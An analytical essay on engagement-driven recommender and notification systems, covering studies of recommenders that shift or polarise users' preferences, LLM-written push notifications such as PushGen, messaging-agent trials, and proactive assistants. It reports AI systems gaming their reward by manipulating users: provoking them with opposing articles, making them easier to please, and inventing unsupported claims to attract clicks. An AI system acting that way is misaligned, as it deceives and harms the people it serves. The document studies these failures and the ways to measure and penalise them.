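Users may leave a service because it gave them what they needed, but a retention metric still counts them as lost. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes a four-week test on the job-matching service Wantedly Visit that compared recommendations meant to retain users with ones meant to produce the most matches. The test counted previously active users as lost if they didn't return during those weeks, which could include people who stopped visiting because they had found a job.

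### Gaining by changing people

A recommender can predict clicks better by learning more about its users or by making them easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study the second possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. The recommender could change users' interests, or drive away users whose interests are hard to predict.

In one simulated news site, showing people a topic made them more interested in it by design, and people visited more often if they liked the top article. A small neural network learned to predict their clicks. In a second version, 20 networks trained in parallel, and the algorithm regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. This version became accurate sooner, but its readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster.

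A short horizon doesn't reliably prevent this. Krueger and colleagues also built a game in which an agent that cooperates loses half a point now but gains a full point at the next step. An agent with a discount factor of zero should never cooperate. Ordinary training usually produced that behaviour, but repeatedly copying the best performers often produced cooperation. Even without copying, Q-learning with a discount factor of zero kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. An agent that has just cooperated tends to do so again, so it wrongly credits its current cooperation with the extra point that its previous cooperation earned.

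A company that trains many policies and releases the one with the best retention in live tests could select a policy that builds habits, even if it trained every candidate only on the next visit.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates an algorithm that recommends 30 political articles to each user. The simulated left-wing and right-wing users become more likely to click on articles from their own side after seeing one from the opposing side. A Q-learning policy first tested what the user liked, then showed mostly opposing articles, and spent roughly the second half of the recommendations on articles from the user's own side.

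Provoking a user with opposing articles can increase total clicks, but only if the policy has enough recommendations left to benefit. Suppose a user clicks on 40% of articles from their own side and 10% from the other, and each opposing article multiplies the own-side click rate by 1.06, an invented figure. After eight opposing articles, that rate is about 64%. If the policy then shows only own-side articles, it gets about 10.4 clicks from 23 recommendations in total, compared with 9.2 if it had shown only own-side articles from the start. Over 16 recommendations, it gets about 5.9 clicks instead of 6.4.

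The polarising effect was an assumption of the simulation, and nothing else changed the users' opinions. A crude policy that recommended at random for ten steps and then kept using the best source earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the algorithm still learned to provoke users when a safer policy would have done about as well. But the similar reward also suggests that, at least in this simulation, a company would lose little by forbidding the tactic.

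In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured how much a recommender might harm users by changing their preferences. Their simulated users gradually adopted preferences that were easier to satisfy with the content they expected to see. Some preferences also made users' choices more predictable, which let a recommender get more engagement. The researchers scored each policy's recommendations by the user's current preferences, their original ones, and the ones they would have developed with random recommendations.

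| Policy | Current preferences | Original preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with a penalty for change | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon policy scored best when judged by the preferences it had helped create, and worst by the other two standards. The short-sighted policy changed people in the same direction, but less. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting where a long-horizon policy would gain by changing people, and they acknowledge that not every real setting is like this. Their simulations show that the problem can occur, but don't measure how often it does.

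### A sleep reminder that kept people up

There is much less field evidence. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much this kind of unwanted influence occurs in practice. The closest evidence comes from *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026), which analyses a 2022 experiment on one of China's largest short-video apps.

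The app had asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For one week, it gave these videos a higher ranking score between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of users. The boost ended once the app had served a user one of the videos. In a sample of 200,000 people, 18.48% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.26% of the control group. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign.

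Luo and colleagues think the reminders revealed an existing taste for celebrity videos rather than creating one. In their account, the recommender had rarely shown some people such videos, so it had little chance to learn that they liked them. When they responded to the reminders, it began showing them more of these videos. The random assignment shows that the campaign increased use, but the explanation rests on how people's feeds changed afterwards, which is weaker evidence.

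Either way, the campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. A notification policy could make the same mistake with a bedtime reminder if it counts opening the reminder as a success. Even if people do like celebrity videos, they may not want to watch them at 3 a.m.

### Impulse and benefit

People can choose something repeatedly and still wish they had less of it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have hoped someone would take the bowl away, though refilling it would probably be right if it had held salad.

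In their model, a person has an impulsive self and a considered self. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, and the person continues automatically. Otherwise the considered self decides. It remains interested after each item with probability q, gets an average value v from each item while interested, and gives up W, the value of doing something else. The expected benefit S and the expected number of items T are

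$$S = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first part of each formula covers the time when the considered self is interested, and the second covers the time after that, when only impulse keeps the person in the app. If S would be negative, the considered self doesn't open the app. With v = 1.6 and W = 1, the same rise in use can have opposite effects on the person.

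| Content | p | q | Items viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Holds considered interest longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Appeals more to impulse | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| Appeals still more to impulse | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

A company that sees only session length can't distinguish the second row from the third. In the last row, the person suddenly quits, even though every earlier increase in impulsive appeal raised use.

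Impulsive appeal isn't always bad, because content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. Suppose the value of each item is 1.6 + p, so it rises with impulsive appeal. The person then benefits most at about 6.2 items, but use keeps rising to about 12.4, where the benefit is zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to benefit only up to about 6.2 items.

The model partly supports training on return visits, because in it the considered self decides whether to come back. But a return shows only that the person expects some benefit, not how much. Notifications may weaken even that evidence, because people can tap one on impulse. The model doesn't cover impulsive taps, and it also assumes that people correctly predict how much they will benefit.

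Content creators may respond to engagement too. In the *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) model, they add attention-grabbing tricks until users get no benefit. If all users are alike and would get some benefit from content with neither tricks nor investment in quality, random recommendations are better for them than engagement-based ones. With two types of user, either method can be better.

### What people say they want

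Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that the site's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then mixed the tweets and asked whether the user wanted to see more like them.

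Overall, people rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher than tweets from the chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated the political tweets lower than the chronological feed's political tweets (by 0.18). The engagement-ranked tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking. Time spent therefore reflected people's overall preferences reasonably well, but not their preferences about political tweets.

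The researchers also simulated a feed made up of the ten tweets each person said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other side and hostility towards the person's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility without narrowing the feed in this way.

Each simulated feed drew from only about 20 tweets, and the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The effects also may not last. Milli and colleagues cite a study that found Facebook's and Instagram's ranking had no significant effect on hostility between political camps two weeks to three months after the study began.

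### Habits people choose

Users may want a habit that a company creates. Someone who installs a language app usually hopes to practise regularly, and Boykis keeps Duolingo's nagging reminders on for that reason. A policy that turns an inactive learner into a daily one may therefore give the learner what they wanted. The same messages from a shopping app might only create a habit of browsing, and visit counts would look the same in both cases.

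Preferences also change for good reasons, such as new evidence or a new interest. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a recommender tied to someone's old preferences would keep hiding politics from them after they had come to care about it. Carroll and colleagues also don't want a system that tries to keep people as they were.

Survey answers also don't always reflect what someone wants. People answering questions about 20 tweets may get tired, and Milli and colleagues' participants wanted to hear less from the other side, which many people would consider a bias. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the considered self's preferences are the real ones, but someone who says they want documentaries may still be glad they watched a comedy after work.

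### Rewarding something better

A company could reward its policy for good survey answers instead of visits. But if it asks about one message in 1,000 and 5% of people reply, a million messages produce only 50 answers, so the policy has to learn mostly from predicted answers. Krueger and colleagues warn that a system trained on human feedback can improve its score by making people easier to please. It is safer to use surveys to find out which types of message people open on impulse and which they value. The company can then reward visits from the second type and set a higher penalty for sending the first. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even small amounts of extra data can help a platform tell the two types apart.

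Another remedy is to penalise a policy for changing people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues do this by adding two scores to the usual reward, one under people's original preferences and one under the preferences they would have if recommendations were random. In their simulation, engagement was about 30% lower with the penalty than under the long-horizon policy without it. A company would have to estimate those preferences from behaviour, and the estimates can make a harmful policy look better than it is. One unpenalised policy had an estimated total score of 7.17 but an actual score of 3.36, though the estimates still ranked it below the penalised policy.

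Behaviour without the system is easier to measure for notifications than for feeds. Carroll and colleagues had to use random recommendations to approximate having no recommender, but an app can withhold promotional messages from a random group and measure how much they use it unprompted. The company can then penalise a policy that pushes use far above that level, though this would also penalise the policy for prompting the language learner who is grateful for the push.

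Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest combining several models. The model that represents the user would not use reinforcement learning, and only models that represent other interests, such as those of creators or society, would plan ahead. This removes the direct incentive to change the user, but Krueger and colleagues' results suggest that the incentive could return if the company keeps whichever version retains the most users.

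Asking users for a goal deals with wanted habits more directly. If a learner chooses g lessons a week and completes n, the reward can be

$$r = \min(n, g) - c\,m$$

where m is the number of messages and c is the penalty for each. With a goal of five lessons, the policy gains nothing from a sixth, so it has no reason to send another message that week. Someone who wants to use the app less can set a limit in the same way.

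A policy could still increase its reward by getting people to raise their goals, so it shouldn't control when or how the app asks about goals. Many people never change their settings, so if the app starts everyone at seven lessons a week, that goal is the company's. The app can set g to zero for people who haven't chosen a goal, which leaves the policy no incentive to send them reminders.

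## Language models that write messages and assistants that start conversations

Most of the policies described so far choose among messages that someone has already written. A language model can write a new message for each item, so a system rewarded for opens can then increase its reward by changing the wording.

Better wording can help the reader. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* cites a test at the delivery company DoorDash in which changing only the text, not the recommended item, raised engagement by 1.8%. But exaggeration also attracts clicks. The survey counts invented urgency and false scarcity, such as "Only 1 left!" for a product with ample stock, as manipulation. It also warns that urgent wording may sway some groups more easily, so a system trained on clicks could learn to target them with it.

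Exaggeration can also increase the number of messages sent. Suppose an app loses 30 future opens when someone disables notifications, and each message carries a 0.1% risk of that. By the break-even rule, a message is worth sending only if it has more than a 3% chance of producing an open. An accurate text with a 2% chance isn't worth sending, but one that hints at a false deadline has a 4% chance and qualifies. If the false deadline also doubles the risk of disablement, the threshold rises to 6% and the message should not be sent. But the extra opens are much easier to detect than the extra disablements.

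### How PushGen writes a notification

Kuaishou's staff can write only a few thousand notifications a day, while people upload at least hundreds of millions of videos. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company automated the writing.

First, a model that handles both images and text describes the video from its frames, speech transcript, title and category. The next model works from the facts in this description, and engineers can check the finished notification against it.

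A language model with 8 billion parameters then writes several candidate texts, each in a set style such as suspense, emotion or practical advice. The engineers trained it on about 70,000 past notifications. They used only notifications with more than 800 views and a click rate above 0.6%. They also required that, of the video views that followed, fewer than 40% were very short, more than half were long, and fewer than 1% led to a "hate" response. Within each topic, they then dropped the notifications in the worst fifth on any of these four rates.

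A smaller model, called a reward model, compares the candidates. Its training data came from small live tests in which people received different texts for the same video, so the popularity of the video or its creator couldn't explain which text got more clicks. If the new text scores s₁ and the existing one s₀, the estimated chance that the new one gets the higher click rate is

$$\Pr(\text{new text wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_0)}}$$

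With scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the higher-scoring message has a 69% chance of winning. The reward model picked the winner in 73.6% of test pairs. Its accuracy ranged from about 70% for pairs with the closest click rates to 79% for pairs with the largest differences.

The best candidate replaces the existing text if the reward model scores it higher. The existing texts came from a general model with 671 billion parameters. The smaller model's texts beat them for 83% of videos with specialised training and 44% without it. Suspense made up about 14% of the winning texts in both cases, while training raised the share of practical texts from 4% to 11%, so the improvement didn't come from writing more cliffhangers.

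In a live test lasting several days, the click rate on the replaced messages rose by 14.08%. Across all notifications for public videos, including those written by people, the click rate rose by 4.026%, and the number of daily users rose by 0.067%.

Bie and colleagues also tried using reinforcement learning to train the writing model directly on the reward model's scores, but decided not to use this method yet. They found that it can teach the writing model to add celebrity names and specific numbers, which attract clicks, even when the video doesn't support them.

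Choosing the best of several candidates applies a weaker version of the same pressure. Suppose 5% of the texts exaggerate and the reward model always scores those highest. If the system writes six candidates per video, about 26% of the chosen texts will exaggerate, although the model that writes them hasn't changed. The system therefore has to check the facts before scoring the texts, so that it can't choose a false one. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* recommends a separate classifier that compares each claim with the records, to catch errors such as invented discounts or wrong delivery times. It also recommends keeping fixed templates for messages such as password resets, where variety has no benefit.

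The PushGen results don't include how many people disabled notifications or complained, or what people did after clicking. Kuaishou also tested *PushDualGen*, which chooses the video first and can then write a text to explain the choice. In a 14-day test on about 150 million users, clicks rose by only 0.43%, but the share of videos that people watched properly after clicking rose from 64.46% to 69.94%, and the share they marked as disliked fell from 0.053% to 0.033%. Measuring only clicks would have missed most of that improvement. These measures still leave out people who found the notification annoying and never clicked.

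### Two trials of messaging agents

Aampe sells software agents that decide when to contact each person, through which channel and with what message. Its employees have published two randomised trials of the system. In the second, the agents assembled messages from parts that marketers had written, such as greetings and offers, so the trial tested the agents' choices rather than text written by a language model.

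Jeunen and Wheeler (2025), in *Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging*, report a two-month trial in a tax-filing app. Half of the 6.4 million users got messages from agents, and the other half got the app's usual campaigns, which followed rules that marketers had refined for years. The agents' messages led to 21% fewer email unsubscribes (90% interval about 20% to 22%). The agents' group also tended to file earlier, though by the deadline the same share of each group had filed.

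Jeunen and Wheeler rule out lower volume as the reason for the fall in unsubscribes, because the agents' messaging volume was stable. But they give no message counts, and elsewhere they say the system needed fewer messages. A stable volume could still be lower than the control group's. They also compared unsubscribes by which system had sent the email, rather than simply by each person's group. If people in the agents' group still got some of the usual emails, someone annoyed by several emails from the agents might have unsubscribed from a usual one, and that would not have been counted against the agents. Counting every unsubscribe in each randomised group would avoid this problem. The agents could also use push notifications, and the trial doesn't report how many people disabled those.

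The other trial, reported in *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026), lasted 11 months and covered 8.8 million people who had stopped using a delivery app for some time. The agents handled messages for 90% of them, and the rest, the control group, got the app's usual messages. For the first four months, marketers kept adding and improving the parts from which the agents built messages. For the next seven months, the agents worked unattended with the existing parts. The table shows the change in the number of days on which people did each thing, relative to the control group.

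| Days with | Four managed months | Seven unattended months |
|---|---|---|
| An open from a notification | +65.3% (±1.31) | +57% (±0.11) |
| Any engagement | +2.8% (±0.19) | +2.4% (±0.21) |
| A sign of interest in buying | +0.3% (±0.23) | +0.2% (±0.27) |
| A purchase | +0.3% (±0.24) | +0.2% (±0.27) |

The intervals have no stated confidence level. For purchases, the interval runs from 0.06% to 0.54% in the managed period and from −0.07% to 0.47% in the unattended period, which includes zero. The interval for opens is about 12 times narrower in the unattended period, and the extra three months can't explain that difference.

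Invented base rates make the gap between opens and purchases easier to see. Suppose that for every 100 days people in the control group are active, they open a notification on 10 and buy something on 20. The agents would then add about 6.5 days with an open, but only 2.8 active days and 0.06 days with a purchase. More than half of the added opens would fall on days when people would have used the app anyway, and the agents would add about 110 days with an open for each added day with a purchase.

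A 0.3% rise in purchases can still be worth a lot to a large delivery company. Jeunen and colleagues don't report how many messages the agents sent or how many people opted out, so readers can't judge whether the extra purchases justified the interruptions. The rise in opens could even come mostly from sending more messages.

The agents' advantage grew during the managed months, held steady for about four months after the marketers stopped, and then declined. Jeunen and colleagues take this as evidence that people need to keep supplying new material, which is plausible given Duolingo's experience with repeated reminders. But fatigue from the volume of messages could have produced the same decline, and the trial had no group in which marketers continued for all 11 months to test this. The 57% is also an average over seven months, and the advantage at the end may have been well below it. A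 post-period like Google's would have shown whether the agents had left recipients less responsive.

### Assistants that contact people first

Aampe's agents send messages for one app, while a general assistant can contact someone about their bills, calendar or work. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) describes one such service, a ChatGPT feature launched in September 2025 that does research unasked and presents personalised updates. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*, access to Gmail and Google Calendar is off by default, and users can rate updates and delete their past ratings. Axios sceptically compared the idea to Clippy, Microsoft's widely disliked animated helper, in *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025).

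OpenAI launched dots in September 2026. A dot is an agent that has its own cloud computer and keeps working between conversations. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it can connect to more than 4,000 apps. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of unprompted help, such as noticing an unexpected rise in an internet bill and finding that a television the user recently bought now costs $300 less.

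According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), users give a dot a goal, choose which apps it can use and define what it can do on its own. A change in a connected app can start a task, such as summarising new posts in a channel the user asked ChatGPT to follow. Since late October, some American subscribers have also been able to let their dot text them updates that "may be relevant". The notes don't explain how a dot decides when an update is relevant enough to interrupt the user.

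Approval protects people from unwanted actions, but each request for it is an interruption. A dot asks before it claims the refund on the television, and purchases through ChatGPT also need the user's consent (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, found the early permission requests natural rather than annoying, though this was one enthusiastic reviewer's impression from his first few days. He could review the dot's recent activity in a list, but everything from the dot arrived in a single long conversation that he couldn't search, so a useful notice could easily get lost.

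Companion chatbots play the part of a friend or partner, and when they message first, their messages look like the messaging-app notifications that mattered most to Pielot and Rello's volunteers. A user may reply out of loneliness or guilt, and a policy trained to get replies would be rewarded for it. Few users will turn off the notifications if doing so feels like ignoring a friend, so the share who do is a poor measure of harm. A company could instead withhold the chatbot's opening messages from a random group of users, then ask both those users and the rest how they feel and how much time they spend with other people.

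### Training an assistant to stay silent

Horvitz and colleagues' rule from 1999, to interrupt only if the expected value exceeds the expected harm, reappears in recent research on assistants. *PRISM* (2026) estimates both the chance that the user needs help and the chance that they would accept it. The assistant speaks only if the second exceeds a threshold, which rises when help is less likely to be needed. A simple rule with this property is

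$$p_{\text{accept}} > \frac{c_F}{c_F + p_{\text{need}}\, c_M}$$

where c_F is the cost of a false alarm and c_M is the cost of failing to help. Suppose a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm. If the user has an 80% chance of needing help, the assistant speaks when the chance of acceptance is above 29%. If the chance of need is 10%, it has to be above 77%. *PRISM* uses slower, more expensive reasoning only for selected cases, and reports fewer false alarms than simpler methods that caught the same share of the moments when help was wanted.

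To score timing, researchers have to count the moments when the assistant was right to stay silent. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) does this by dividing a person's activity into short moments and having the assistant either step in or stay silent at each one. The choice of denominator matters here as much as it did for unfollows. Suppose an assistant considers 200 moments a day, and the user wants help at four of them. If it catches 90% of those and wrongly speaks at 5% of the others, it sends about 13 messages a day, of which roughly 10 are unwanted. The false-alarm rate is 5% of the moments when the user didn't want help, but 73% of the messages sent. The assistant makes the right decision at 95% of all moments, which is lower than the 98% it would score by never speaking.

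Several benchmarks use first-person video of someone doing a task. *PROVIA* (2026) detects mistakes in tasks such as cooking by adding up evidence until it crosses a threshold, which is set to allow 0.1, 0.5 or 1 false alarm per minute of correct work. The strictest setting allows about one false alarm in an 11-minute recipe. At that rate, an assistant that ran for 16 hours a day would produce 96 false alarms a day, more than the number of notifications most people in Pielot, Vradi and Park's study got from all their apps. Keeping to one false alarm a day would require a limit about a hundred times stricter.

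*MemoProAgent* (2026) tests something closer to a personal assistant, using a benchmark that combines first-person video with a year of personal memories, most of them irrelevant to the moment. An assistant gets credit only if it says the right thing at the right time and is silent otherwise. Strict accuracy rose from below 10% to 37.5% when the assistant retrieved memories from an organised store and had to judge whether a memory justified an interruption, not just whether it was relevant. A small amount of reinforcement learning raised it to 42.4%. The remaining 57.6% includes missed moments and wrong content as well as false alarms, but an assistant that fails this often is hardly ready to interrupt people without limits.

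People may tolerate a message that comes a little too early. In a study of 20 people using *Pro²Assist* (2026), an assistant for tasks with several steps, three noticed messages when it should have been silent but found them acceptable, because they were mostly early reminders about the task. One participant was still scooping peanut butter when the assistant said to move on. The participants had chosen to try an assistant and were busy with the task it was helping with, so they were probably more tolerant than someone who gets an irrelevant text at dinner.

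Results from different benchmarks are hard to compare. The survey *Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant* (2025) leaves out a combined results table because each method uses its own dataset. Some studies also use a language model to judge whether a message was timely. Such a judge doesn't get tired of interruptions, so it can't replace a weeks-long test with real users.

### When one assistant speaks for many services

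Caps, minimum gaps and quiet hours work for an assistant much as they do for an app. They may work better, because an assistant connected to ten services can hold their messages and deliver them together, as in Fitz and colleagues' three daily batches. But the services also send their own notifications, so if an internet provider and a dot both warn someone about the same bill, the dot has added an interruption. The total number of interruptions falls only if people turn off the original alerts, which they will do only once they trust the assistant not to miss anything important.

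Randomly withholding messages still measures uplift, but the company has to measure a different outcome. Visits and opens are poor measures of an assistant's value, since a person can read a complete answer in the text message and do nothing more. A useful assistant might reduce the time someone spends in apps. For the notice about the television, the company could count refunds that people would otherwise have missed. It shouldn't randomly withhold fraud warnings, so the experiment can cover only messages that do little harm if they arrive late or not at all.

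When users turn off notifications, their reason is even harder to interpret than when an app mixes promotions with service messages, because one refusal can now cover many services. The company therefore needs to let users mute a single service or topic, and should count those refusals separately. A dot's texts arrive through the phone's messaging service, so turning off the ChatGPT app's notifications wouldn't necessarily stop them, and OpenAI's logs may not show that someone has muted the conversation.

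Off-policy evaluation works for the decision to send or hold back a message the assistant has already drafted, because a log can record the probability of each choice and engineers can weight those records as before. Weights for the exact wording would be useless, because a language model may never write the same sentence twice. Engineers can instead group texts by topic, style or urgency, but they then have to assume that messages within a group have similar effects.

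An assistant that sends messages on behalf of many services also has to choose between them. If a provider pays to have its offer mentioned when someone's internet bill rises, the message is both help and advertising. A higher rate of accepted offers wouldn't show that the assistant chose well, because users can't see any cheaper offers it left out. The company can test whether payments change the recommendations by running the assistant with and without them on the same user needs and the same offers.
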